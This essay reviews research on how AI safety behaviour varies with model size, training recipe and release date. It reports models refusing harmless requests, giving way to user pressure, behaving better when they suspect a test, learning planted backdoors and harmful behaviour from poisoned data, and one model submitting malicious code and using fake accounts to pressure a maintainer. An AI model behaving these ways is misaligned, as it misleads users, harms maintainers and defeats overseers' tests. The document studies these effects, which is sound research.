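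A company can also make its models refuse more requests. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote all 270 harmful instructions as harmless ones and counted how often each model still refused. Two of the newest Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, refused 33.5% and 25.9% of the harmless instructions, more than other Claude models did. Among the seven Claude models, those with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions (ρ = −0.89), so some of that family's progress may come from greater caution about all requests. Across all 72 models, the correlation was close to zero (ρ = −0.10), so greater caution can't explain the general trend with release date.

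Some behaviours vary with release date, but others do not. When a user pushed a model to accept something false or unwise, the oldest third of 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. But the style of a model's response depended on its developer, and Parikh found that release date did not explain these differences. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings and offer an alternative, while Google's more often cited their own rules.

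### Models that suspect a test

Newer models also seem more likely to recognise that they are being tested, which can change their scores even if their behaviour in ordinary use stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before their release, reports more generally in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

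Anthropic's audits measure suspicion of a test more directly. An investigator examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge rated whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of how much, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour.

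An earlier experiment on OpenAI models suggests that suspecting a test can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*, when researchers removed signs of this suspicion from the models' written reasoning, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

If s is the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

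s·(rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s)·(rate when it doesn't)

Suppose, with invented figures, that these two rates are 10% and 25% for every model, and that s rises from 20% to 60% in a year. The measured rate then falls from 22% to 16%. A regression would show an improvement of six percentage points per year, even though no model had become safer when it didn't suspect a test.

When a newer model behaves better in a safety test, it is hard to tell whether the model has improved or suspects it is being tested. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). Newer Claude models behaved better when AISI and Anthropic investigated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations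 disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible.

Adding release date to a regression removes only the part of this effect that rises steadily with time. If larger models recognise tests more often than smaller ones released on the same day, the coefficient for size still includes that difference, and larger models look safer than they are. Researchers can directly measure how much models suspect they are being tested and compare those with similar levels of suspicion, or they can make tests harder to recognise. AISI built a test environment that imitates the use of a coding agent inside an AI company, and models in it much less often considered that they might be in a test than they did in the standard version.

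## What happens when size is varied and the training recipe is held fixed?

AI researchers can train models of several sizes on the same data by the same method, so they don't have to rely on release date as a crude measure of differences in training. They can then repeat the training with new random seeds, which set a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. The closest equivalent in biology is a selection experiment, in which researchers breed animals for large or small bodies over many generations under the same conditions. They often breed several separate lines, which correspond to seeds. But selecting for size also changes other traits influenced by the same genes, whereas an AI researcher can set the number of parameters directly.

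### The Pythia models

Pythia is a family of models built for this kind of comparison. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. Two smaller models have since extended the range down to 14 million. Release date, developer and training text therefore can't explain a difference between two Pythia models.

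Training compute could still explain differences between the models. Every model processed the same number of tokens, so compute is proportional to size, and no regression on the finished models can separate the two. The 154 copies of each model saved during training help a little, because they allow models of different sizes to be compared at equal compute. For example, the 6.9-billion-parameter model had used as much compute a fifth of the way through its training as the 1.4-billion-parameter model had used by the end, but this compares a partly trained model with a finished one.

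*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size. Accuracy was mostly consistent between runs of the same size, but two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters became unstable and were outliers. A researcher with only one run of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier. Even runs with similar accuracy often chose different answers. Their agreement on individual questions was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

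Chance also affects safety. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. The models came from 25 sets of training data, with three pretraining runs on each set and two safety-training runs after each of those. The data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often prompts written to get past safeguards succeeded, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of examples in safety training for 19%. So about half of the variation among these same-size models came from random seeds. If a researcher trains only one model at each size, this kind of variation can be mistaken for an effect of size.

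### Robustness with and without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested ten Pythia models and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a small data set) to sort texts into two classes. The six tasks included recognising spam, judging whether a film review is positive and checking whether two passwords match. An automated attack then altered each text to make the model change its answer. Howe and colleagues counted only texts the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a weak model couldn't look fragile merely because it was often wrong.

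Among models without safety training, larger ones were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed.

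Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers over repeated rounds on attacked texts labeled with the correct answers. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, although each round took more computation.

Size and training therefore interact, as temperature and body size do in the leg bones of birds. In a simple form,

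robustness = a + b·log(size) + c·rounds + d·log(size)·rounds

The effect of size is b + d·rounds, so it depends on how much safety training the models have had. If b is near zero and d is positive, a study of models with no safety training will correctly find no effect of size, and a study of models with many rounds of it will correctly find a clear effect.

A model that starts out more robust has less to learn, so needing fewer rounds doesn't by itself prove that d is positive. On spam, however, larger models did not consistently start out more robust, so faster learning is the likelier explanation. The sign of d can also depend on the training. When Howe and colleagues trained models with a weak attack and tested them with a strong one, small models gained more than large ones.

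*StepSafe* (2026) applied the same safety data and settings to two Qwen3 models of different sizes and measured the accuracy of their safety verdicts. In this small example, safety training made size matter less.

| | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Gain from doubling size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.2% | 68.0% | 3.8 points |
| After training | 76.5% | 77.2% | 0.7 points |

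In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of a standard safety-training method produced fewer harmful answers than the ordinary version at three Qwen3 model sizes, and its advantage grew with size. The effect of size therefore depends on the training method, so any report of that effect needs to state which method was used.

### How much training does a larger model need?

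The answer also depends on what the researcher holds equal. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) re-analysed Howe and colleagues' Pythia data to estimate how much training it took to reduce the attack's success rate on spam to 10%. The number of training examples needed scaled as model size to the power −0.42, and the compute as size to the power 0.60. In the same training runs, a model ten times larger thus needed 62% fewer examples and four times as much compute, but as a share of its pretraining compute it needed 60% less.

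The training recipe in those runs varied somewhat with model size. To keep compute similar, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest one in Canale's analysis for five. The attacks used in training grew stronger over the rounds, so small models were trained on the strong attacks later, which may have made them look slower to learn. The four smallest sizes did share a recipe, but their exponent for compute, 0.25, has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the exponent is positive or negative.

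Canale therefore ran a new experiment, training the base models of all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with the same recipe. The experiment measured how many examples it took to bring three unwanted behaviours below fixed targets.

| Unwanted behaviour | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Examples needed by a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 61% to 96% | about 68% as many |
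| Choosing a false answer | 53% to 12% | about 9% as many |
| Choosing risky answers about power, survival or wealth | between 37% and 48%, no clear trend | about 30% as many |

A behaviour can therefore get worse with size without becoming harder to correct. Larger models agreed with users far more often, but the data do not show that they needed more examples to stop. The 68% in the first row is uncertain enough to be consistent with no trend.

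The 9% for false answers is partly due to the largest models starting close to the 10% target. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent for compute rose from 0.09 to 0.57. By this measure, a model ten times larger needed about 37% as many examples, compared with 12% for the original target measured in the same way. The result for risky answers barely changed under this check.

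The experiment also shows that relying on one seed can mislead. In the first run at 72 billion parameters, the habit of agreeing with users was so hard to remove that the trend seemed to turn sharply upwards. Two more runs met the target after 128 to 256 examples, much like the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the upturn mostly disappeared.

### Larger models also learn harmful behaviour faster

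If larger models learn from fewer examples, harmful examples should affect them more. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), using 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful, and measured how much its harmfulness score rose on a scale from 0 to 1. One data set contained answers to harmful requests, another contained politically biased text, and a third taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year.

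Their regression gave each model series its own baseline, so it estimated how learned harmfulness varied with size within a family. After five passes through the data, a model ten times larger had learned about 0.15 more harmfulness from the harmful answers and 0.09 more from the biased text, assuming the regression used natural logarithms. For insecure code, the estimate was 0.06 and not statistically significant.

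This controls for family better than most studies do, but not completely. The regression assumes one slope for all series, but for harmful answers, the estimated slope for Google's Gemma-2 was −0.063, compared with an average of +0.063. In the extended 2024 version of the paper, Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain the difference, or that the smallest Gemma-2 model is unusually vulnerable. Separate baselines can't remove such differences within a series. The eight series also come from only four developers, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the standard errors imply.

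The score is biased towards showing a link with size because it rises both when a model stops refusing and when its harmful answers are more specific and convincing, which larger models are better at. Bowen and colleagues propose comparing how fast models learn harmful and harmless behaviour. If larger models learn both faster by the same amount, the trend reflects faster learning in general and is weak evidence about safety.

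Other experiments with harmful training data have had different results. *PoisonBench*, which tested 22 models, found that the effect of size on resistance to corrupted preference data varied between model families. Researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute put harmful documents into pretraining data and found that about 250 were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Judged by the number of documents needed, larger models are no more vulnerable. But if a developer trains a larger model on more text, 250 documents are a smaller share of that text, so the larger model is more vulnerable when judged by the share needed.

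### Giving way under pressure

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. They asked five Qwen2.5 and three Llama chat models 568 factual questions, then objected by expressing simple doubt, appealing to an expert, expressing distress, or saying that other people disagreed. They wrote five versions of each type of objection.

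| Model | Switched from a right answer to a wrong one | Switched from a wrong answer to the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 3B | 23.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 15.1% | 22.9% |
| Llama 1B | 34.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3B | 44.2% | 17.8% |
| Llama 8B | 31.9% | 33.3% |

Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that pushback would do more harm than good at every size. It did in the small models, but by 7 or 8 billion parameters, the models gave up right answers and corrected wrong ones at about the same rate. The rate of correcting wrong answers rose steadily with size in both families, while the rate of giving up right ones rose and then fell. Differences in question difficulty may explain part of this pattern, because each model could give up only the answers it had right, and a small model's right answers probably come from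 easier questions.

One of their earlier results did not replicate. In a previous study that used a single sentence for each kind of pressure, distress had seemed much more effective than simple doubt on Llama 1B, with an odds ratio of 4.0. With five versions of each sentence, Llama 1B switched only under distress on 30 questions and only under simple doubt on 35, which is not a detectable difference. The earlier result therefore depended on the particular sentences used. In the new data, Llama 8B did switch more under distress, and Qwen 7B switched more under simple doubt.

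Aamir and Bin Adil tested finished models, so the training recipe was not held fixed. The two smaller Llamas also derive from the 8-billion-parameter model, so they provide little independent evidence. Still, the Qwen2.5 results differ from Canale's. Canale found that larger base models agreed more with the user's stated views, whereas the 14-billion-parameter chat model tested by Aamir and Bin Adil gave up right answers less often than most of the smaller ones. Chat training might explain the difference, but so might the tests, since Canale's trend came mostly from political questions and Aamir and Bin Adil asked about facts.

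### Limits of fixed-recipe experiments

Controlled suites are small by current standards. By the usual formula, the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, took about 2.2 × 10²² operations to train, roughly 150 times fewer than DeepSeek V3. Some behaviour may appear only in much larger models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and checked whether they then behaved badly on unrelated questions. As a control, they also trained each model on secure code. Only two models became clearly worse with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so with only one seed. An experiment that stopped at 12 billion parameters would probably have missed this effect.

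Even there, size was only part of the explanation. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version both have 671 billion parameters, but across the two seeds the finished model lost 3.1 and 4.4 points on a 10-point scale, while the base version lost 1.3 and 2.3. The length of training also mattered. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no broad misbehaviour until step 8 of 40, when it had already learned 93% of the coding task.

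Suites built from released models include larger models but are less controlled. Canale used the same corrective recipe for every Qwen2.5 model, but the models differ in architecture and pretraining settings.

A recipe can also suit one size better than another. Every Pythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models below 410 million parameters lost accuracy late in training, so their final versions were not their best. Biderman and colleagues expected their batch size and architecture to hurt small models, but the small models performed about as well as others of their size. In Canale's experiment, the smallest Qwen2.5 model lost so much general ability during correction that it met the targets for false and risky answers in only one of six runs.

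Adjusting the training recipe to each size avoids this problem but makes the recipe a confounder again. For each model, Schreiber and Goldstein separately chose a learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They also found that a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misbehaviour in GPT-4o. Some of the trend they found across model sizes could therefore come from the rule used to set the learning rates.
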